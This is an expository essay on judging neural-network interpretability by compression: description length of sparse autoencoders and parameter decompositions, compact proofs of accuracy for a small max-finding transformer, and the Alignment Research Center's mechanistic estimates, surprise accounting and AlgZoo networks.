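These figures ignore the autoencoder's errors. To recover the activations at the original precision, Bob needs corrections, which take fewer bits to send than the original numbers because they are smaller. If the autoencoder explains a share *R* of the variance and its errors are bell-shaped and evenly spread, each correction takes ½ log₂(1/(1 − *R*)) fewer bits than the original number.

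| Variance explained | Total per activation | Saving per activation | Activations needed to pay for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors ignored | 586 bits | 5,558 bits | 18,000 |
| 99% | 4,179 bits | 1,965 bits | 51,000 |
| 85% | 5,679 bits | 465 bits | 217,000 |
| 57% | 6,263 bits | −119 bits | Never |

The last two rows use the shares of variance that Korznikov and colleagues reported for a trained autoencoder and for one with random, frozen directions. Their activations had a different size, so the table only illustrates the principle. Bob could regenerate a random dictionary from a short seed, so sending it would take very few bits, but it would still lose 119 bits on every activation. Description length can therefore separate a trained dictionary from a random one even when their other scores are close.

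Even if Bob accepts the errors, the tenfold saving is misleading, because Alice could also send the 768 numbers less precisely. An ideal code that allowed errors of 15% of the variance would need about 1,050 bits without a dictionary, so the fair comparison is between 1,050 bits and 586.

Researchers who count only active entries can prefer a worse explanation. An autoencoder with a million entries might look sparser because it needs 24 of them per activation instead of 32. But naming 24 entries out of a million takes more bits than naming 32 out of 16,384. The total would be 593 bits per activation, and the dictionary would take 6.4 billion bits.

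In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed choosing autoencoders by description length. They trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. Very large dictionaries tended to memorise whole digits, and very small ones had entries for fragments. Dictionaries of intermediate size gave the shortest total description, and their entries looked like pen strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues also asked that people be able to understand each entry on its own, which a short description does not guarantee.

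However, the dictionary adds fewer bits per activation as the data grows. A dictionary of 100 million bits adds a tenth of a bit per activation when spread over a billion activations. With enough text, even a dictionary with millions of entries can add little to the description length per activation, though a person would need years to read it.

### Splitting up the weights

The shortest description of an activation may not use the quantities that the network uses. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, gives the example of a language model that represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Naming the animal and its strength takes about 18 bits, while sending all 50 attributes at 8 bits each takes 400. But some of the model's circuits respond to furriness in general, and a diagram drawn from the shorter code would connect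 each of these circuits to every furry animal. Bushnaq suggests starting from the weights instead, dividing them into simple circuits and then checking which directions those circuits read.

He and his colleagues published two methods for this in 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which they tested mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

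*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece detects one direction *v* in its input and writes one direction *u* to its output. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 has to stay, while one with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without affecting the output.

Training minimises a weighted sum of penalties. The largest part penalises changes in the model's predictions when the method removes unimportant pieces, either at random or in the combination an adversary finds most damaging. Other penalties apply to the number of important pieces per token, pieces that are important on many tokens, and the size of the remainder.

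Testing different combinations of removals rules out a trivial solution. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training example that gives the right output on that example, and declare all the others unimportant. Each example would then need only one piece, but the pieces would form a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. This solution fails when the method leaves some of the other pieces on, because they interfere with the output. Testing combinations also exposes two pieces that cancel each other out, because removing only one of them does harm even though removing both doesn't.

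About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and each token needed an average of 205. Many had roles that a person could describe. For example, two pieces in one attention layer together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers could change which emoticons the model predicted by editing a single piece.

The pieces don't shorten the description of the network as a whole. Each consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original matrices. The description is shorter for a single token, because the 205 pieces involved contain less than 3% as many numbers as the matrices.

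That count also leaves out the information needed to choose which 205 to use. The network that estimates importance has about 400 million parameters in its layers, six times as many as the whole model under study. In a two-part code, Alice can run this network and send Bob only the resulting list, so its size doesn't count. But predicting how the model will treat a new sentence requires either that network or a good understanding of when each piece matters.

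Accuracy was also limited, since the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 with only the important pieces switched on. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training compute. The adversary could do far more damage by searching for harmful removals, raising the divergence from the original predictions to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like better robustness, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in parts of the network that barely affect the output.

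They want a short description of the computation, including what happens at each nonlinear step, and acknowledge that the description length of the parameters in use is "merely a proxy measure" for this. Some of their pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along *v* or against it, like the neurons that Cammarata divides into poles. They know of no general way to measure how simple a piece's computation is.

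A process can be hard to predict even when a short rule describes it correctly. One example is the rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The rule is easy to follow, but no one has proved that repeating it always leads to 1. By Feynman's benchmark, we don't understand this process very well, even though its description is very short.

### The cost of making sense of the parts

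In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) count the bits needed to write down a network's parts and how they connect, which they call *representation complexity*. To this they add *interpretation complexity*, the further description needed to relate those parts to concepts a person already has.

A scientist modelling noisy data has to weigh a model's errors against its length, but researchers already know exactly what a network computes. Gauderis and colleagues therefore fix a tolerance in advance and look for the shortest explanation within it. The tolerance applies to each part separately, so errors in two parts can't cancel out, as they sometimes do in causal scrubbing.

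Suppose that one way of dividing up a network takes 10,000 bits to write down and 2,000 to interpret, while another takes 6,000 to write down and 7,000 to interpret. The second compresses the network more, but it is a worse explanation because it takes 13,000 bits in total rather than 12,000. Under the paper's *parsimony criterion*, a more compact division improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation.

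This follows almost directly from defining the total as a sum. The hard part is arriving at the 7,000. Gauderis and colleagues accept that this figure is subjective and concentrate on the representation, which a computer can optimise. They prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to divisions that people find easier to interpret. But designing such a code requires knowing which divisions those are. They appeal to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned real explanations, though their own proofs do not depend on it.

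### Compression without explanation

Without an interpretation term, the measure rewards *quantisation*, which means storing weights less precisely. Engineers often use 4 bits per weight instead of 16. The description is then a quarter of the length and the network behaves almost the same, but nobody understands the network any better.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) explains why some networks tolerate compression better than others. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. If one in a billion possible settings of the weights is good enough, specifying a good one takes about 30 bits, because log₂ of a billion is about 30. The share of settings that are good enough is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the tolerated error. The exponent λ, called the *learning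 coefficient*, describes how quickly good settings become rarer as ε shrinks.

If a model has a single weight *w* and its error is *w*², then λ is ½. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter narrows the acceptable range of *w* by a factor of 100, so specifying *w* takes 6.6 more bits. If the error is *w*⁴, then λ is ¼, the range narrows only by a factor of 10, and specifying *w* takes 3.3 more bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for *n* training examples, there is a two-part code whose excess length over the ideal code grows as λ log *n*, apart from smaller terms.

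They then estimated λ for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at different stages of training, and measured how much they could compress each one before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a larger λ were usually less compressible. For quantisation, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This supports compressibility as a measure of how much information a network's weights hold, but doesn't show what that information is.

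Generic compression could instead serve as the baseline. An explanation that shortens a network's description by a factor of three would then be unimpressive, because quantisation to 4 bits shortens it by a factor of four. The account of InceptionV1's curve circuit achieved a factor of about 50 by treating many of the neurons as rotated copies of one another, a regularity that a person can state.

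Training code poses a harder problem for this measure. Lillicrap and Kording noted in 2019 that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Together with the training data and the random seed, that code specifies every weight. A hundred lines of 40 characters take about 32,000 bits, whereas 25 million weights at 16 bits each take 400 million. The code would be 12,500 times shorter than the weights and would reproduce them without error on hardware that repeats calculations exactly.

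One reply is to count the training data as part of the description, which would then be long because ImageNet's photographs take up far more bits than the network. But the photographs are public, and if Bob already has a copy, Alice needn't send them. Another reply is to limit Bob's computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. A strict limit would exclude retraining the network but not a quantised copy, which runs as fast as the original.

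Lillicrap and Kording concluded instead that neuroscientists should study how brains learn and develop, because the rules of learning and development may be much easier to understand than the finished brain. But someone who knows a network's training script understands only how the network was produced, not how it works.

### Blueprints and engines

Bushnaq doubts that the trade-off between length and accuracy is the central issue. He compares himself, wondering how GPT-4 can talk, to a 17th-century scholar wondering how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to learn how a combustion engine works. He doesn't need a blueprint of every plate and cable, and debating how detailed it should be would help him little. For language models, Bushnaq wants a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself, without training a model.

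He reasonably guesses that much of the information in GPT-4's weights is memorised facts and common word sequences. If so, discovering the model's equivalent of the engine might shorten the total description by only a tiny fraction, while finding a slightly better way to store the facts could shorten it more.

Some people who replied to him doubted that such a sketch exists. One thought that any short account might be disappointing, and that the illuminating one might be tremendously complex. Another asked how much worse than GPT-4 the program could be, on how wide a range of tasks, and how many lines it could have. These questions are again about the trade-off between length and accuracy. Considering that trade-off may not help researchers find a sketch, but they will need to consider it when judging whether a proposed sketch accounts for the model.

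Jason Gross, who works on compact proofs, replied that Bushnaq was considering the wrong length. Gross wants to compress the record of the network's computation on every training input, not its list of weights. He thinks a frame-by-frame account of the car's motion would eventually convince the scholar, provided the scholar knew about sparks and burning fuel. The remaining work would be to compress that account until the scholar could understand it as a whole.

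This also answers the objections about quantisation and training scripts. If the bracket network does 10,000 multiplications per string, the record for all strings of twenty brackets has about 10 billion steps. Quantisation shortens the numbers in each step without reducing the number of steps. A training script only tells Bob how to get the weights, so he must still work through all 10 billion steps. An argument that one activation tracks the running depth could cover every string at once.

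Counting bits doesn't quite capture this, though. Given the weights, a program of a few lines can generate the whole record by running the network on each string in turn, so the record already has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense. Gross's answer works only if length means the number of steps someone has to check, which is how researchers measure a compact proof.

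## Proof length as a measure of explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy on some distribution of inputs is at least a certain number, *b*. They score the explanation by how much computation it takes to check the proof, and also measure how close *b* is to the true accuracy.

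Each proof consists of a program and an argument on paper. The program reads the network's weights and outputs *b*. The argument shows that, whatever weights the program reads, *b* never exceeds the accuracy of the network they belong to. One short argument covers every network with the same architecture, so nearly all of a proof's length comes from running the program. (The argument treats the network's arithmetic as exact and ignores rounding errors.)

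Neither the length of a proof nor the accuracy it guarantees is a good measure of understanding alone. Anyone can prove that a network is right at least 0% of the time without looking at it, and anyone can find its exact accuracy by running it on every input. Gross explained to Daniel Filan in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP that people with no understanding can also prove any bound in between. For example, if they run a perfect network on half of the inputs, they have proved that its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation is useful to the extent that it gives a better bound than this method does for the same amount of work.

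The method is a severe form of ablation. The program gives the unexplained parts of the network whatever values would do the most damage, so errors can't cancel out. If someone wrongly thought that the bracket network only counts brackets, any bound they proved from that idea would still be true, though it might be very weak.

### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tried this on networks that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random inputs, and the networks' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

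Each network is a transformer with a single attention head, no MLP and only 8,320 parameters. It gives its answer at the last position. The attention head can bring information there from any of the four positions, and a direct path carries the last number straight to the output. Two 64-by-64 tables describe most of what the head does. One gives the attention score of each number for each possible last number. The other gives how much attending to a number raises the score of each possible answer.

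The researchers found a simple mechanism. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time a number's value increases by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the input. Attention is proportional to *e* raised to this score, so 40 gets 3.4 times as much attention as 39 and 12 times as much as 38. The head then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 38, about 92% of the attention goes to 40, and the network outputs 40.

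Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers also hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed essentially the same when the researchers removed the effect of position on attention.

### Fewer cases to check

The brute-force proof requires running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues proved that the network's answers on some inputs determine its answers on others.

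For the input 5, 50, 20, 31, the network is wrong if another answer, such as 44, scores higher than 50. Each of the four numbers raises or lowers the score of 44 relative to that of 50, in proportion to the attention it gets. We write these effects as *a* for the 5, *m* for the 50, *b* for the 20 and *q* for the 31. If we ignore position and the direct path, 50 scores higher than 44 whenever *a* + *m* + *b* + *q* is negative.

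Now suppose the network gets both 5, 50, 5, 31 and 20, 50, 20, 31 right. Then *m* + *q* + 2*a* and *m* + *q* + 2*b* are both negative. Their average is *m* + *q* + *a* + *b*, so that is negative too, and there is no need to check the original input. (Rescaling the attention so that it adds up to 100% doesn't change any of these signs.)

The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If it also assumes the worst possible order each time, about 180,000 cases remain. The computation required grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64 possible numbers), compared with the fifth power for brute force, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

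The sub-cubic proofs also avoid going through every possible third number, because attention falls off quickly below the largest number. A number four below the largest gets about 1/140 as much attention, so its exact value makes little difference. The program can treat all numbers at least that far below the largest as one case and assume the most harmful of them. If another number is closer to the largest than this chosen gap, the program counts the input as wrong, even though the network usually gets it right. In the network the researchers studied most closely, about 6.9% of inputs were counted as wrong for this reason.

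Shorter proofs also replace the tables with simpler approximations. The attention table has 4,096 entries, but a single score for each number captures almost all of it.

| Proof | Operations to check | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
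| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| The same, without multiplying out either one's matrices | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to the nearest power of two. The operation count for brute force looks too high. Running a network of this size once should take about 65,000 operations, so running it on all the inputs should take about 1.1 trillion. The cubic proof would still take about 30,000 times fewer operations than that.

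The cubic proof takes 34 million operations and proves that the network's accuracy is at least 95.3%. Someone with no understanding of the network could use the same number of operations to run it on about 500 inputs, which would prove an accuracy of at least 0.003%.

The step from cubic to sub-cubic loses 25 percentage points and saves only a factor of 16, but the saving grows with the vocabulary. With the 50,000 tokens of a typical language model, 50,000³ is 125 trillion, while 50,000² is 2.5 billion.

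The proofs' advantage over brute force grows with input length. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. They estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Some of a bound's tightness depends more on proof technique than on knowledge of the network. Suppose one quantity is either 0 or 10, and another is always its negative. Their sum is always 0, but minimizing each separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the predictable part of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. Without this technique, the basic sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. A weak bound may therefore mean that nobody has found the right technique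 yet.

### Do shorter proofs contain more understanding?

Gross and colleagues make two claims: that shorter proofs need and provide more understanding, and that more faithful understanding gives tighter bounds.

To test the claim about length, they measured understanding separately from length, using *unexplained dimensionality*. This is the number of free values someone would still have to fill in to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves a separate score for each of the 64 answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs, about a billion values in all. The cubic proof leaves only the entries of the head's tables, the direct path's table and two small tables for position, a total of 12,800, which rounds to the 16,000 in the table above.

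Across the 102 kinds of proof, shorter ones generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. This measure is still partly circular. If a proof leaves a table of 10,000 values unexplained, the program normally has to go through those values, so a larger table means a longer proof almost by definition. The correlation also depends mostly on the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the rest, because 100 of the 102 proofs are variations on the sub-cubic one. Among those 100, a proof that leaves fewer dimensions unexplained can be longer. For example, simplifying the attention table halves the unexplained dimensions but doubles the number of operations.

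A more independent measure would be how well people could predict the network's answers after reading each proof's assumptions. I suspect the cubic proof would do badly. Gross told Filan that this proof requires only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. It doesn't require knowing that this token is the largest, or why the head attends to it. So most of the saving in computation comes from a fairly small amount of understanding.

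There is also some less formal evidence. The researchers could not find a way to check the copying table with little computation, and they don't understand how the head implements copying. They did learn that the direct path depends little on the last number, because averaging the path over all possible last numbers barely changed the bound. But they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, so the evidence that short proofs provide understanding is weak.

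The claim about faithfulness has better support because it rests on comparisons between different networks under the same kind of proof. The 151 networks vary in how well a single score per number describes their attention tables. A standard measure of this is the ratio of a table's largest singular value to its second largest, which averaged about 620. In one class of proofs, networks with higher ratios had tighter bounds, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation. An increase of 260 in the ratio, from one standard deviation below the average to one above, went with a bound about 5 percentage points closer to the true accuracy.

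Some of this relationship is also built into the method, because the proofs subtract a penalty for whatever the simplified table leaves out, and a higher ratio means that the table leaves out relatively less. The result mainly confirms that the method penalises unfaithful explanations in practice, which a useful test has to do.

Comparing all the proofs together gives the opposite impression, because those that use more understanding prove lower accuracies. Gross and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding also compress the network more, which usually loses information. A proof that guarantees 70% accuracy in 2 million operations may therefore reflect more understanding than one that guarantees 95% in 34 million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the tightness of a bound as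 a sign of an explanation's accuracy, and the length of its proof as a sign of its simplicity. Ranking explanations by both measures requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

### Small errors that become large bounds

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call structureless noise. An explanation leaves out many small numbers in the weights that seem to have no effect, but a proof has to show that they have none.

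For example, suppose that each of 100 units has an error of 0.01 or −0.01. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each of these errors by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01 again. In the worst case, all the products have the same sign, and the total is 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1.

| | Typical error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
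| At the start | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After one layer | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| After two layers | 0.01 | 1 |
| After three layers | 0.01 | 10 |

A proof that uses only the sizes of the numbers, not their signs, has to allow for the worst case at every layer. Ruling out the worst case requires checking how the signs in one layer combine with the signs in the next, and a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

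Even a single attention head has this problem, because its attention table is the product of four matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and multiplied what remained. They then looked for the largest difference this remainder could make between the attention scores of two numbers. On the same scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7.

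| Method | Largest difference | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the matrices one after another, row by row | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The true effect is about a quarter of the difference between 39 and 40, so it rarely matters. With a bound of 97, the proof has to allow for the network attending more to 30 than to 40. In this network, handling attention row by row cut the proven accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

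The researchers also tested whether the remainder was noise by replacing its numbers with random ones of similar size. The largest difference averaged 1.31 with random numbers, about four standard deviations below the actual value of 1.85, so the remainder evidently has a little structure. The researchers suspect that training allowed larger errors for larger numbers because a large maximum usually exceeds the next-largest number by more.

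Multiplying out four matrices would be practical even in a large network. The calculation gets much harder when there are nonlinear steps between the matrices, as in an MLP. Gross told Filan that someone would then have to consider all the ways those steps might interact, which is about the same as running the network on every input.

### A short proof that nobody can follow

Checking even the shortest of these proofs takes about 2 million operations, so nobody follows it step by step, but a person can read the argument on paper and see how it divides the inputs into cases. In this example, the reader can also connect those cases to the mechanism, because Gross and colleagues had already worked out the mechanism.

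That need not be true in general, because the score counts only the computation needed to check a proof, not to find it. The sub-cubic proofs already use this. They need a list of how far below the largest number the others must be, and the simplest way to compute that list takes longer than brute force. Checking the list is fast, so the proof still counts as short. A computer could likewise search for years and find a short proof that depends on regularities no person has a name for.

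Mathematicians have argued about a similar case since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Many accepted that the theorem was true but complained that the proof didn't explain why. A short machine-made proof about a network would show that the network has some structure that makes checking easier, but someone would still have to work out what that structure was. If a network is understood only when a person understands it, proof length can at most measure how much there is to understand.

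Gross sees a use for proofs that doesn't require a human to read them. He told Filan that an automated system for interpreting networks needs a target it can't cheat. He thinks it is hard to know how far to trust the neuron descriptions that OpenAI's models wrote, whereas anyone can grade a proof by its length and its bound.

### Whether worst-case bounds ask too much

These are among the best-understood trained transformers, yet the most compressed proofs guarantee only 28% accuracy for networks that are right 99.9% of the time. Either the explanation has a large gap or the standard is too strict.

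Gross and colleagues mostly take the first view. They see weak bounds as evidence of gaps in understanding, such as not knowing why the errors in the four matrices don't build up. But they also speculate that in many cases there is no short reason, one that people could understand, why noise doesn't build up. If so, a better explanation couldn't supply the missing percentage points.

The experiment with random numbers supports this second view. If the remainder were pure noise, it would contain nothing to explain. But the bounds that take little computation depend on the sizes of the numbers, so they would presumably still be far above 1.31. The score would then penalise an explanation for leaving out noise.

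A worst-case bound is also a poor way to measure a network's average accuracy. Running the network trained to find the largest of 20 numbers on 10,000 random inputs would give its accuracy to within about 0.15 percentage points, whereas the cubic proof shows only that its average accuracy is at least 88.4%. A proof is more useful when rare inputs matter, since a sample would probably miss them. Because the program bounds the accuracy separately for each group of inputs, it can give extra weight to the groups that matter most. Gross warned Filan that the bounds might be much worse with this weighting.

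One compromise would be to prove what one can about the structured parts of a network and sample the rest. Filan suggested checking a few randomly chosen entries of the matrix product instead of computing all of it. Gross thought this was promising but had not worked through the details, including how to combine the results from different paths through the network. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which funded his team's project, go further and drop the demand for proof.

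### Attempts on larger networks

Follow-up work has mostly studied small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to an MLP, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that many of the networks it could not prove a bound for did not fit its explanation. According to Gross, the tedious part of the proofs, which bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one, carried over almost unchanged to both tasks.

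In 2025 he was advising a project on small language models. The project uses a *crosscoder*, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers together. In the proof, the researchers would first calculate the loss the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect, and then bound the effect of the crosscoder's errors. They would do this for every feature instead of every piece of text, and then bound how much each pair of features can interact.

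Checking pairs of features takes roughly as much compute as running the network n² times, where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is 100 million runs, so the proof would be shorter than brute force only on a dataset with more than 100 million inputs. With 10 million features, as in the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, it is 100 trillion runs.

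Gross expected the bounds to be worthless almost regardless of how much computation the proof used, because the crosscoder's errors would grow so quickly from layer to layer. The plan was therefore to skip that part of the proof and measure only the interactions between features. If a pair of features would add a large error to the proof, a list of separate features misses something about how they interact, and researchers could look at that pair next.

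*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead searches vision models for circuits automatically, using software built to verify neural networks, and gives provable guarantees about the circuits it finds.

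## Estimating behaviour from weights without running the network

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) equates explaining a trained network with producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, calculated from the weights instead of measured on examples. The estimate can be a best guess rather than a proven worst-case bound. In practice, it should be at least as accurate as an estimate obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

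The center's researchers made such an estimate for the network that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of several numbers. Their estimate roughly followed the reasoning of the cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of bounding them. It came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians already make estimates like this about things they can't prove. A random whole number below *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. Nobody can prove how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime, but if the two events were independent, the probability would be about 1/(ln *N*)², which gives roughly 5,200 such pairs below a million.

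*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a general rule of treating two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. The rule can give badly wrong estimates. For example, it predicts 5,200 pairs below a million in which *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime, when the only such pair is 2 and 3. That estimate has to be abandoned once someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Proofs are much harder to find than these estimates because a proof has to rule out every such connection in advance.

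The same reasoning works on a network. The earlier network has two hidden units, *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), which add up to the absolute value of *x*. Suppose we give it a new output, ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1), and its inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hidden unit then has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the two were independent, their sum would have a variance of 0.68, and treating the sum as normally distributed would give an average output of 0.24. But the two units are never active together, which reduces the variance to 0.36 and the estimate to 0.15. The true average is 0.17, and the estimate is still off because the sum isn't normally distributed.

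### What an estimate has to beat

Someone who knew nothing about this network could estimate its mean output by running it on *n* random inputs and averaging the results. The typical error would be σ/√*n*, where σ = 0.35 is the standard deviation of the output. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs.

| Estimate from the weights | Result | Error | Random runs with the same typical error |
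|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units treated as independent | 0.238 | 0.071 | 24 |
| Correlation between them included | 0.153 | 0.014 | About 640 |

The second estimate takes a few dozen arithmetic operations, far fewer than 640 runs would need, so it is more efficient than sampling at that level of accuracy. Sampling with several thousand runs would be more accurate, unless the explanation also covered the shape of the distribution. A single estimate can be close by luck, so a fair comparison averages the squared error over many networks.

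The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures a *matching sampling principle*: every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that allows an estimate as good as sampling for any given amount of computation.

The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a requirement that is meant to exclude disguised sampling. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, and the best available argument implies that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator may use those 100 results only for those 100 inputs, so its estimate rises to just 0.0001. The rationale for this counterintuitive rule is that if the network really always outputs 1, there is a reason, and the estimate should change when someone supplies that reason. In the Alignment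 Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the center's researchers admits that they have no clear definition of "mechanistic".

### Surprise accounting

The center also has a stricter standard, for deciding whether an explanation is complete. Jacob Hilton set it out in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024):

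total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the explanation assigns to what the network does.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs go to a top half and a bottom half, each made of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines the two halves. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

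One explanation relies only on the final gate being an OR. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations it can receive, so each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of 0.415 bits. The total is 106.25 bits over all the inputs, plus 1 bit to specify that the gate is an OR instead of an AND.

A rival explanation is that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. Every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other, and the NOT gates are arranged to match. "Something or its opposite" is always true, so the behaviour is no longer surprising.

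| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

In the third row, someone who had found the pattern of NOT gates would have 16 of the 23 bits of the full explanation, but the score would have improved by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who used the total to decide whether a line of work was promising might therefore give up too early, although the total is useful for comparing finished explanations.

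This resembles a two-part code, except that the shortest two-part code for the outputs would be roughly "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits. Surprise accounting gives no credit for that description, because it doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE, and checking it case by case would take the original 256 bits.

The method does accept a lookup table when nothing else has a lower total, as may happen with memorised facts.

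The number of bits depends on what else the circuit might have been. Specifying the final gate takes 1 bit if every gate had to be an AND or an OR, but 4 bits if it could be any of the 16 possible two-input gates. For a trained network, it is much less obvious which alternatives to count.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge. The networks belong to four families, each trained on a different simple task. The family that the center's researchers have studied longest is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, which means they read one number at a time and update a few hidden units after each.

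With only two numbers, the task is to point to the smaller one. In an ideal network that has read both numbers, one hidden unit holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which it falls short. The trained network, which has 10 parameters, does nearly this, but when the two numbers are close it weights them unequally by about 1 part in 2,048, so it can make a mistake only when they are almost identical. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, this predicts one error in 2π × 2,048, or about 13,000, pairs, which is very close to the measured rate. A test on 13,000 random pairs would find one mistake on average and would have a 37% chance of finding none.

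The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the easy regions, and 22 for two near-equalities at 11 each. The Alignment Research Center counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select its weights. Its researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, though they did not measure the amount of optimisation in training.

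| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equal | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Nothing competitive | No |

The researchers analysed the smallest network case by case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so for three numbers they had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and for ten they looked for features instead. They worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They extended this idea to write a network by hand with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to the handwritten ones.

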